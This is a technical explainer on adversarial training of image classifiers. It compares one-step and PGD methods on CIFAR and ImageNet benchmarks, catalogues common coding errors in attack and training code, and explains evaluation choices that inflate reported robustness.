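Results from separate papers are hard to compare because their networks, schedules and test attacks differ. In April 2026, Pan and Yao published results for all these approaches under their FastAT protocol, which holds most of these factors fixed. The table shows mean accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with standard deviations and times for CIFAR-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
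|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| Free | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% ± 2.19 | 1,924 | 25.00% | 18.15% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 26.29% | 19.55% |
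| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM scored 37.28% instead of falling to zero because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD and also averages the weights. Pan attributes this result to the averaged weights. Because the score depends on these two safeguards, it doesn't show that FGSM training is stable on its own.

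The random start was unreliable over the protocol's 100 epochs. Its standard deviation was 5.33 points, more than ten times that of N-FGSM. N-FGSM was also 4.7 points more accurate on average and took about the same time. Its stronger noise needs no extra gradients, so there is little reason to prefer the random start.

FGSM-PGI, LIET and NuAT scored about two points higher than N-FGSM but took roughly 35% to 50% longer to train. Their scores are within 0.21 points of one another, which is too close to rank them on three runs each. FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of the random start designed for smoother convergence, was the fastest method on CIFAR-10, at 1,824 seconds. It scored 48.64%, so it beat N-FGSM on both speed and score there.

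Some rankings reversed on harder datasets. NuAT was the best one-step method in the table on CIFAR-10 but the worst on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where it scored below plain FGSM. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of its clean accuracy across runs was 14.39 points. ELLE's runs were very unstable on CIFAR-10 but steady on Tiny-ImageNet, where it scored 18.81%, about the same as N-FGSM. Free training scored seven points above plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 but below it on Tiny-ImageNet.

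LIET, FGSM-PGI and PGD with weight averaging stayed near the top on every dataset, which fits Pan and Yao's description of the rankings as broadly preserved. The rankings of the methods above were not preserved, so a result on CIFAR-10 alone is weak grounds for choosing a method for a different dataset.

NuAT may have failed more because of its settings than because of its underlying idea. Pan found that a related method with a nuclear-norm penalty scored 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with a penalty weight of 4, and 27.15% after he reduced the weight to 1.25 and strengthened a second penalty. The weight of a consistency penalty will probably need to be tuned again for a new dataset.

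### Do one-step methods beat PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. The claim easily holds when the comparison is with plain PGD training. NuAT was 5.8 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and took less than half the time, and LIET was more accurate on all three datasets.

Weight averaging removes nearly all of this advantage. PGD with averaging scored higher than every one-step method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET led PGD by 0.11 points, less than the 0.16-point standard deviation of the PGD runs.

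The paper states that the one-step methods used weight averaging, but its separate PGD entries leave this uncertain. That plain FGSM avoids collapse suggests they did. If so, the fair comparison is with PGD with averaging, and the results support the more modest claim that the best one-step methods come within about half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 in roughly 40% of the training time.

A method that uses one attack step can still be slow if its penalty takes a long time to compute. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than either version of PGD training, and was less accurate than PGD with averaging.

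The benchmark team also has a stake in the ranking. Pan was the first author of the papers that introduced LIET and the FGSM-UAP family, and Yao was a co-author of both. The team reimplemented every competing method, so it may know the best settings for its own methods better than for the others. This does not show that the results are biased, and the team has published its code and configurations so that others can check. But LIET's position near the top would be more convincing if an independent run reproduced it.

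### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan later proposed a remedy that acts on the weights instead of the attack. It uses the exponential moving average that the FastAT protocol already keeps:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

Here w is the current set of weights and w̄ is the average. The average responds to changes over about 2,000 updates, or roughly five epochs, so it is still close to the earlier, robust weights when w suddenly loses robustness.

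After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on the 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far, the program replaces w with w̄ and continues training. It waits at least three epochs between resets and resets at most five times.

Pan chose the threshold based on the training runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the collapses he observed, it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the same run first reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.94%.

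The reset is used with a training loss that combines a nuclear-norm penalty with a squared penalty on the difference between clean and adversarial scores. With this loss alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 50.7% in two runs and collapsed to about 7.5% in the other two. With the reset added, four runs averaged 50.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.20. This is about the same as PGD with weight averaging, and a run took 1.05 hours compared with about two for PGD.

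Only one of those four runs triggered a reset, and it did so three or four times (different parts of the paper give different counts). The evidence for the reset therefore comes mainly from that run, though it is good evidence. The comparison of thresholds used the same run up to epoch 18. A reset at a fixed epoch, without any monitoring, also saved the run, with a final accuracy of 49.99%.

The other runs provide weaker evidence. With one seed, the unguarded run collapsed and the run with the reset rule did not, but the rule never triggered, so it cannot have prevented a collapse.

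In that unguarded run, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed near 59%, while test accuracy fell to about 26% under 50-step PGD and about 8% under AutoAttack. A rule based on validation accuracy would have missed this drop. Pan attributes the gap to memorisation of the validation data, but held-out images should behave much like test images, and the weaker validation attack may account for part of it.

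Four runs without a collapse are consistent with a wide range of failure rates. Pan gives 53% as the 95% upper limit on the collapse rate, because at that rate the chance of seeing no collapses in four runs would be 0.47⁴, or about 5%. Even if the rule had no effect and half of all runs collapsed, four healthy runs would occur one time in sixteen.

The reset does not fix plain FGSM training. It gave 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28%, because the average drifts along with the weights and soon is no longer robust. Without a limit on the number of resets, the program made 68 of them in 100 epochs.

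Pan reports 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, higher than any method in the FastAT results. The rule never triggered in those runs, so the improvement is due to the training loss. Pan tuned the loss's penalty weights separately for each dataset but took the other methods' results from the benchmark without retuning them, so part of the lead may come from tuning.

### Evidence from ImageNet and other architectures

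Results on full-sized ImageNet photographs are scarcer. Wong and colleagues compared random-start FGSM with free training on a ResNet-50, measuring robust accuracy with PGD and ten restarts. At a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 43.43% for FGSM and 43.28% for free training. At 4/255, it was 30.18% for FGSM and 31.08% for free training. FGSM training took 12 hours and free training took 52, but FGSM's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at 2/255 and 5 points lower at 4/255.

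"Fast is better than free" reports no PGD training results on ImageNet, so its comparison doesn't show that FGSM training matches PGD training there. In earlier ImageNet experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, even two-step PGD training beat free training.

On ImageNet, De Jorge and colleagues tested three methods that need equal compute and found a collapse only at the largest perturbation budget. They measured accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

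| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM with random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |

At perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM was more robust than the random-start version, and at 2/255 it was also slightly more robust than N-FGSM. A remedy is therefore unnecessary when the budget is small enough, and the random start can reduce robustness. At 6/255, the network had some robustness with the random start and none without it.

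The random-start method scored 36.86% here at 2/255, but 43.43% in the earlier experiment, which started training on smaller images and differed in other ways. This gap is much larger than any difference between the three methods at that budget, so we can learn little by comparing figures across papers.

Nearly all of these experiments used ResNet-family networks. De Jorge and colleagues also trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training was stable at 8/255 but collapsed at 10/255, while N-FGSM remained stable up to 16/255. None of these comparisons includes a vision transformer, so anyone who trains one with a single-step attack should check for a collapse with multi-step attacks, whichever remedy they use.

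## Which coding errors undermine the attack and the training loop?

A coding error in an attack rarely stops the program. Training finishes with a plausible robust accuracy, so the error stays hidden until someone tests for it. Audits have documented several such errors in published code, including a missing sign operation and attacks that discard successful adversarial examples. Other errors follow from simple arithmetic or from how PyTorch handles gradients. In the PyTorch fragments below, `x` holds the clean images, `y` their labels and `x_adv` the attacked images.

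### A budget on the wrong scale

Training programs usually normalise an image before passing it to the network: they subtract the mean of each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of CIFAR-10's red channel is about 0.247. These lines add the perturbation after that division:

```python
z = (x - mean) / std
z_adv = z + (8/255) * grad.sign()
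```

A change of 8/255 in the normalised value `z` changes the pixel by only 0.247 × 8/255, or about 2/255, which is a quarter of the intended budget. In normalised units, the budget for this channel should be (8/255)/0.247, which is 0.127 instead of 0.031. Each channel needs its own budget.

The error is most misleading when it affects both training and testing, because the program then reports robustness to changes of 2/255 as robustness to changes of 8/255. The difference is large, since N-FGSM's robust accuracy on ImageNet more than halved between budgets of 2/255 and 6/255. The error also makes FGSM training look stable, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw such training collapse on CIFAR-10 only at budgets above 6/255.

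Clipping can go wrong in the same way. `z_adv.clamp(0, 1)` would be correct for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, but a normalised value of 0 corresponds to the channel's mean brightness, about 0.491, and a value of 1 to about 0.738. The clip therefore raises every pixel value below 0.491 to 0.491 and lowers every value above 0.738 to 0.738, regardless of ε. The opposite mistake is to leave the pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 and still use ε = 8/255. The attack then changes each pixel by about 0.03 of a brightness level, which has almost no effect.

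Two tests catch all of these errors. With ε = 0, the attack must return the clean image unchanged. With ε = 8/255, FGSM should change pixels by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, but with the first error it changes them by only about 2. Making normalisation the first layer of the network prevents that error, because the attack code then handles only pixel values from 0 to 1.

### Errors that audits have found

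DEEPSEC is a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) examined four of its attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM. Carlini's own FGSM code reached 66% on the same network, a result he cites from the project's issue tracker. DEEPSEC's BIM succeeded on 75.6% of images, although earlier work had reported 100%.

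Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Plain FGSM is deterministic, so it should give the same result every time on the same network and images. Drawing a new sample of 1,000 test images for each run would explain a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Running FGSM twice on the same inputs and comparing the outputs is therefore a quick test for unintended randomness.

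The platform's PGD training also differed from Mądry's recipe. It mixed clean images into the loss, used a small network and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. Mixing in clean images is a legitimate variant, but its results provide little evidence about the original method. DEEPSEC concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training beat PGD training, and Carlini suggests that these differences may explain the result.

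In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-ran the evaluations of several published defences, using 100 test images for each. The table lists the main fault in four of them.

| Fault in the original attack | Defence | Original robust accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign operation | Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 1% |
| No sign operation | Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% |
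| Only ten steps | Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% |
| Gradients that vanish | Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |

The corrected attacks often changed more than one setting. For the first two defences, for example, they also took more steps, so the missing sign may not explain the whole drop.

**Omitting `.sign()`** makes the update `delta = delta + alpha * grad`. Gradient entries are often tiny, so the pixels hardly move. If an entry is 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, 50 steps change the pixel by 0.0005, less than a fiftieth of a budget of 0.031. As a test, one step from the clean image should change almost every pixel by exactly the step size, except those at the edge of the valid range.

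Taking too few steps weakens the attack. Five BIM steps of 1/255, for example, can change a pixel by at most 5/255, so they never reach a budget of 8/255. Printing the largest change reveals this error in BIM but not in PGD, because PGD's random start already puts some pixels near the edge of the budget. A safer check is whether the number of steps times the step size is at least ε for a clean start, or 2ε for a random one.

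An attack needs enough steps to correct its direction as well as to reach the edge of the budget. The ensemble's original attack took ten steps of 0.003, which add up to 0.030, just under the budget of 0.031. It could get close to the edge only if every step went in the same direction, which left no room to correct a mistake. Pintor and colleagues cut robust accuracy to zero by taking 100 steps.

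They also propose a test for attacks that stop too soon. It records the best loss so far and checks how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the share is 1% or more, the attack was still making progress. Any improvement in a ten-step attack comes in the last ten steps, so the share is 100% and the test can't distinguish a good attack from a bad one. Doubling the number of steps and comparing accuracy works for attacks of any length.

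**Returning the last point.** Many attacks end with `return x_adv`, which returns the image from the final step even if an earlier image fooled the network and the final one did not. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. The fix is to store the most damaging image for each input and return that.

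The effect of checking only an attack's last point depends on the network. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss change abruptly. For 23% of its test images, PGD found an adversarial example but ended on a point that was not adversarial. If those are 23 of the 100 images tested, counting them as successful attacks would lower robust accuracy from 67% to 44%. An ordinary adversarially trained network had no such cases. Training loops also use the last point, but this does less harm because the weight update needs only an image with a high loss.

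### The same attack in different libraries

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. They allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and measured robust accuracy across a range of budgets. Their score compares areas under the resulting curve:

optimality = (A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_best)

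A₀ is the area if no attack ever succeeds, and A_best is the area when each image is assigned the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack. If A₀ is 9 and A_best is 4.5, an attack that leaves an area of 5.4 scores (9 − 5.4)/(9 − 4.5), or 80%.

On CIFAR-10 with the usual cap on the change to each pixel, Foolbox's BIM scored 94.6%, close to the 97.5% of the original APGD code. FGSM scored 62.9%, and ART's version of APGD scored 77.5%. With a budget on the sum of all the changes instead, ART's version scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original.

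The large gap for ART came from a default setting. Its APGD made five random starts instead of one and reached its limit on passes before it had tried smaller budgets. Without that limit, extra starts would make an attack stronger, so the score does not prove that ART's algorithm is wrong. The original code wasn't always best. On ImageNet, with the usual cap, it scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noted that the two used different default losses.

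*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists coding errors that are mostly crashes in other attacks, such as an index that runs out of bounds. Unsuitable defaults are harder to notice than crashes because they make a network look robust without raising an error. The paper therefore advises users to audit an attack's code before relying on it. A practical way to do this is to run two libraries on the same network with the same loss, steps and starting points, and compare the results image by image.

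### Attack errors that follow from the arithmetic

**The code doesn't clip to the pixel range.** The line `x_adv = x + delta` can produce values below 0 or above 1, which no image file can store. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can become −0.3. The attack can then use images that a real attacker couldn't, so it understates robustness, and the model trains on impossible images. The pseudocode that Wong and colleagues print for PGD, "free" and FGSM training clips the perturbation to ±ε but leaves out this second clip, so a literal copy would contain the error. Checking the smallest and largest values in `x_adv` will reveal any that are out of range.

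**Clipping around the wrong image.** This line centres the budget on the previous step instead of the clean image:

```python
x_adv = torch.clamp(x_adv + alpha * grad.sign(), x_adv - eps, x_adv + eps)
```

If the code clips each BIM step to within ε of the current image instead of the original, a step smaller than ε never reaches the limit and the clip does nothing. Ten steps of 2/255 can then change a pixel by 20/255. This makes the network look less robust than it is in testing and produces training examples far outside the intended budget.

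A related error is to set `x_adv = x` and then update `x_adv` in place with `+=`. Both names refer to the same data, so the update also changes the original image, and the difference between them is always zero. The test should therefore compare the result with a copy saved by `x.clone()` before the attack, and check that the largest change is close to ε but no greater.

**Wrong sign in a targeted attack.** An ordinary attack raises the loss for the true label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label:

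```python
x_adv = x_adv + alpha * grad_true.sign()     # away from the true label
x_adv = x_adv - alpha * grad_target.sign()   # towards the target label
```

A minus sign in the first line makes the correct class more likely, so accuracy can rise above the clean figure. A plus sign in the second line makes an already unlikely class even less likely, so accuracy barely falls. These mistakes are easy to make because papers use different conventions. Pintor and colleagues define the loss so that the attacker minimizes it, while Mądry and colleagues define it so that the attacker maximizes it. Printing the relevant loss before and after the attack shows whether it moved in the right direction.

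**Small gradients can round to zero in half precision.** The smallest positive number in this 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. If a gradient entry for one image is 2 × 10⁻⁶, averaging the loss over a minibatch of 128 images reduces it to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel doesn't move. Images that the network classifies with high confidence have the smallest gradients, so the attack fails on them first.

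Summing the loss instead of averaging it avoids the division. Multiplying the loss by a large positive constant also works, and the attack doesn't need to undo the scaling because it doesn't change the gradient's sign. Comparing the number of exact zeros in the input gradient under half precision and 32-bit arithmetic tests for the problem. Wong and colleagues used half precision for part of their computation and still obtained networks that resisted PGD.

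Vanishing gradients are also documented in other settings, such as defensive distillation, which trains a network whose class probabilities are so extreme that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. On such a network, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 99%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to zero.

One test on a small linear classifier can expose several of these errors, because the correct answer is known. The three-input classifier from the first FGSM example has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a clean score of 0.30, and the attack uses ε = 0.1.

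| Attack code | Final score |
|---|---|
| Correct | −0.05 |
| Wrong sign | 0.65 |
| Budget multiplied by 0.247 | 0.21 |
| Five steps of ε/8 | 0.08 |
| Ten steps of 0.02, clipped around the previous step | −0.40 |

An attack with a budget of 1 can turn any image into any other, so it should fool a real network almost every time. A coding error can cause it to fail, but so can other problems. When Pintor and colleagues removed the budget, APGD still failed on two to five of ten images for each of five published robust networks. They attribute this to the attack getting stuck where the loss is flat, and consider the original evaluations of those networks unreliable.

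### Errors in the training loop

**Leftover gradients.** In PyTorch, `loss.backward()` computes gradients for the weights as well as the input, and adds them to any gradients already stored. This code therefore updates the weights with more than the adversarial loss:

```python
loss_fn(model(x + delta), y).backward()   # attack: also stores weight gradients
delta = eps * delta.grad.sign()
loss_fn(model(x + delta), y).backward()   # adds to the stored gradients
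optimizer.step()
```

With FGSM, the accumulated gradient is the sum of a clean gradient and an adversarial one. This is twice the gradient of Goodfellow's mixed loss, so training may work well enough that the error goes unnoticed. With ten-step BIM, the update uses the sum of eleven gradients, only one of which comes from the finished example. If the gradients point in similar directions, the update is also about eleven times too large.

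Calling `optimizer.zero_grad()` after the attack clears the weight gradients left by the attack's backward pass. Using `torch.autograd.grad(loss, delta)` in the attack is cleaner because it returns the input gradient without storing any gradients. One way to test the loop is to check that every stored weight gradient is empty or zero just before the final backward pass.

The input gradient also accumulates if the attack doesn't clear `delta.grad` between steps. BIM then follows the sum of all its gradients so far. For the loss d(1 − d), with a budget of 1 and steps of 0.2, correct BIM ends up alternating between d = 0.4 and d = 0.6, on either side of the peak, where the loss is 0.24 at both points. The faulty version continues past the peak to d = 1, where the loss is 0.

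**Stored examples.** Here, the program attacks the training set once, before the first epoch:

```python
x_adv_all = attack(model, x_all, y_all)
for epoch in range(epochs):
    train(model, x_adv_all, y_all)
```

If the training loop reuses stored adversarial examples, the network only has to resist that fixed set. Comparing accuracy on the stored examples with accuracy on fresh ones reveals the problem. The same problem occurs if the loop attacks a copy of the network that is never updated.

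**Augmentation after the attack.** Random crops and flips must come before the attack, and the loop must keep the result. In this version, `augment` makes a new random choice each time:

```python
delta = attack(model, augment(x), y)
loss = loss_fn(model(augment(x) + delta), y)
```

If the program computes a perturbation for one crop but adds it to another, the perturbation acts much like random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. Augmenting the finished adversarial image is less harmful because the image and perturbation move together, but the network may still respond differently to the shifted pattern. A programmer can check for these errors by saving the tensor that the attack produces and confirming that the weight update uses exactly the same one.

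### Dropout and normalisation modes

PyTorch's `model.train()` selects training mode, in which dropout switches off random parts of the network and batch normalisation uses the current minibatch's statistics. `model.eval()` selects evaluation mode, in which dropout is inactive and batch normalisation uses its stored averages.

One serious error is to call `model.eval()` before the attack and never switch back. Dropout then stays off, and the mean and variance stored by batch normalisation stop updating. If this happens in the first minibatch, they keep their initial values of 0 and 1, so the layers no longer normalise. Leaving the network in training mode during a test is just as wrong, because each prediction then depends on the other images in the minibatch. Classifying an image alone and then as part of a minibatch can reveal this error, since the scores should match up to rounding in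 evaluation mode.

The attack inside the training loop can work with the model in either training or evaluation mode. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) report that TRADES makes its examples in evaluation mode, while code from Mądry's and Rice's groups uses training mode. They compared the two modes on CIFAR-10, using PGD training with a budget of 8/255.

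| Network | Clean, training mode | Clean, evaluation mode | AutoAttack, training mode | AutoAttack, evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 83.48% | 48.51% | 48.75% |
| SENet-18 | 82.20% | 84.11% | 48.72% | 48.95% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% | 86.33% | 51.58% | 51.24% |
| GoogleNet | 83.97% | 85.26% | 48.73% | 48.83% |
| DPN26 | 83.67% | 84.56% | 48.50% | 48.30% |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 87.38% | 52.19% | 51.93% |

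Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on every network and changed robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. With random-start FGSM training on WRN-34-10, a wide ResNet, it also raised clean accuracy from 82.93% to 84.00%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.06% to 43.66%.

Pang and colleagues recommend evaluation mode because training mode updates the stored averages at every attack step, which mixes in statistics from unfinished examples. By default, PyTorch gives each new minibatch a weight of 10%, so with a ten-step attack and one pass for the weight update, only about 15% of the stored average comes from finished examples. But this may not be why clean accuracy changed, since unfinished examples are generally closer to clean images and might be expected to help it. Another possible reason is that attacks made in evaluation mode are slightly weaker against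 the network in training mode.

Weight averaging can also leave a network with the wrong statistics. PyTorch stores the normalisation averages separately from the weights, so this loop misses them:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    for a, w in zip(averaged.parameters(), model.parameters()):
        a.mul_(0.9995).add_(w, alpha=0.0005)
```

The averaged network then keeps whatever statistics it started with. Pan found that averaged weights tested with stale statistics scored no better than chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10. He recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images before each measurement in his study of the collapse. Without this step, he could no longer see that the averaged weights stayed robust while the current ones collapsed. If an averaged network scores at chance, stale statistics may be the cause, so it is worth recomputing them before concluding that training failed.

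### Settings that look harmless

A training setting can matter as much as a coding error. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, and programmers often copy its value from an earlier project. Among 21 adversarial training papers that Pang and colleagues list, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 1 × 10⁻⁴. With PGD training on WRN-34-10, these values gave very different robustness:

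| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

The lowest weight decay reduced accuracy by more than 7 points under PGD and nearly 6 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points, so someone who tracked only clean accuracy would miss the drop. Smaller values made the network learn faster at first but overfit sooner. Lowering the learning rate before overfitting began didn't remove the advantage of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The effect was smaller for random-start FGSM training, where raising weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ improved accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.99% to 44.06%.

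Changing the minibatch size without adjusting the learning rate caused a similar loss of accuracy. When Pang and colleagues doubled the minibatch from 128 to 256 images on the same network, accuracy under PGD fell from 56.60% to 52.90%. Doubling the learning rate as well brought it back to 56.09%. On a ResNet-18, switching from the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%.

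These results don't include the variation across seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but a 7-point gap is larger than most claimed improvements between methods. PyTorch's SGD optimiser applies no weight decay by default, so omitting that argument can cause the same kind of drop. Printing the optimiser's settings at the start of each run and reproducing a published baseline before changing anything can help catch this error.

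### A correct training step

The following step trains on PGD examples in 32-bit arithmetic. It assumes `x` holds augmented images with values from 0 to 1 and the network normalises them itself. For BIM, `torch.zeros_like(x)` replaces the random start. Random-start FGSM uses `steps = 1` and `alpha = 10/255`, and needs monitoring for a collapse.

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

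eps, alpha, steps = 8/255, 2/255, 10

model.eval()                                      # fixed statistics, no dropout
delta = torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)   # random start
delta = (x + delta).clamp(0, 1) - x               # valid pixels

for _ in range(steps):
    delta.requires_grad_(True)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y, reduction="sum")
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, delta)      # stores no weight gradients
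    delta = delta.detach() + alpha * grad.sign()  # raise the loss
    delta = delta.clamp(-eps, eps)                # budget around the clean image
    delta = (x + delta).clamp(0, 1) - x           # valid pixels

model.train()                                     # switch back for the update
optimizer.zero_grad()
F.cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y).backward()   # same x as in the attack
optimizer.step()
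```

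## Which evaluation choices inflate the reported robustness?

Even when the code is correct, the reported robust accuracy can be far too high, because the researcher chooses the attack, the number of steps, how to combine the results, which network to test and what to compare it with. Each of these choices can raise the reported accuracy without making the network harder to fool.

### Testing only with the training attack

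A network may resist little beyond the attack it was trained on. FGSM training is the extreme case, but training on iterative examples can have a similar effect. Na and colleagues' best cascade-trained network classified 42.5% of BIM images correctly at a budget of 4/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists only 15% accuracy for cascade training under a stronger attack at almost the same budget.

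Testing only with PGD can also be misleading. These mean accuracies on CIFAR-10 come from Pan and Yao's benchmark. SSAT, Kim and colleagues' method, shortens the FGSM step for each image.

| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.70% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| LIET | 56.69% | 56.12% | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| PGD | 48.35% | 46.74% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
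| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.28% | 54.17% | 50.49% |

SSAT is 5.2 points more accurate than plain PGD training under 50-step PGD but 6.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The ranking of LIET and PGD with weight averaging also reverses. Going from 10 to 50 PGD steps lowered SSAT's accuracy by less than a point, so more steps would not have exposed its weakness. AutoAttack uses another loss and other kinds of search, and some of these evidently found errors that PGD missed.

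### Too few steps

The number of attack steps matters most on networks that have lost their robustness. During the collapse that Pan recorded, the network had 86% accuracy against three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD defeated it. Pan suggests that the loss around each image had become so flat that short attacks stalled, while longer ones still reached the misclassified region.

Ten PGD steps can also be too few. On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored 25.37% under 10-step PGD, 21.63% under 50-step PGD and 14.41% under AutoAttack, so 10-step PGD overestimated its robustness by about 11 points.

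Carlini argues that any realistic attacker who can compute 10 or 100 steps can also compute 1,000, so there is no reason to limit the test to a short attack.

### Averaging over restarts

Suppose each random restart has a one-in-five chance of fooling the network on a particular image. Averaging over ten restarts scores the image as 80% robust. But an attacker needs only one success, and the chance that the network withstands all ten restarts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

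Averaging over different attacks also inflates the reported robustness. Xia and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 110 combinations of loss and attack method, using a perturbation budget of about 6/255. CAT is a variant of adversarial training that adjusts the label of each adversarial example.

| Training method | Mean over all attacks | Strongest single attack | Worst case for each image |
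|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 77.6% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 81.8% | 62.1% | 56.4% |
| CAT | 82.3% | 61.3% | 56.4% |

The mean overstated the robustness of the PGD-trained network by 21 points. It also made CAT look almost five points better than PGD training, although the two are equal in the worst case. Averaging the results of more attacks made the PGD-trained network look more robust than testing it with ordinary PGD alone, which had given 62.3%.

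### Choosing the checkpoint on test data

If 100 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best test score would be about 2.5 standard errors too high. That is 1.3 points on 10,000 images and 4 points on 1,000.

The real effect is usually smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints make similar errors. In Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment, it was 0.2 points. That is small compared with the effect of a weak attack, but about the size of the differences between the best one-step methods in the FastAT results.

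A separate validation set does not guarantee a sound choice either. Pan describes two collapsed networks that looked healthy on validation images:

| Measure | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, 10-step PGD | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| Test accuracy, AutoAttack | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD directions | 0.055 | 0.854 |

The cosine shows a problem with the first network but not with the second, whose test accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD. Pan proposes multiplying the validation score by the cosine, which would have ruled out the first network's checkpoint.

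Pan attributes the second network's gap to memorising the validation data, but this explanation remains doubtful. Neither choosing the best of 100 checkpoints nor sampling error can explain a 34-point gap. Running the same attack on both sets of images would show how much of the gap comes from the weaker validation attack, but Pan gives no 10-step test result for this network.

The clean test accuracy of 92.6% was a clue, since the healthy runs scored 79% to 81%. When clean accuracy is this unusual, it would be sensible to run AutoAttack once on the validation images before the final test.

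### Reporting one seed

Without resets, half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. At that rate, a single run would show no collapse half the time, and the best of three runs would show none seven times out of eight.

As with ELLE, a mean can hide a split between runs. For N-AAER on Tiny-ImageNet, Pan lists a mean of 8.74% and a standard deviation of 11.65 points. Two runs at about 17.0% and 0.5% would produce these figures, and 0.5% is the accuracy of random guessing with 200 classes. Listing the result for each seed would show whether the runs split this way.

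### Comparing methods trained under different settings

A new method can appear better than others because its network was trained on more data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the leading RobustBench entries of the time, including two network designs that Gowal and colleagues had trained both with and without external data.

| Network | Without external data | With external data |
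|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-20 | 56.82% | 62.76% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |

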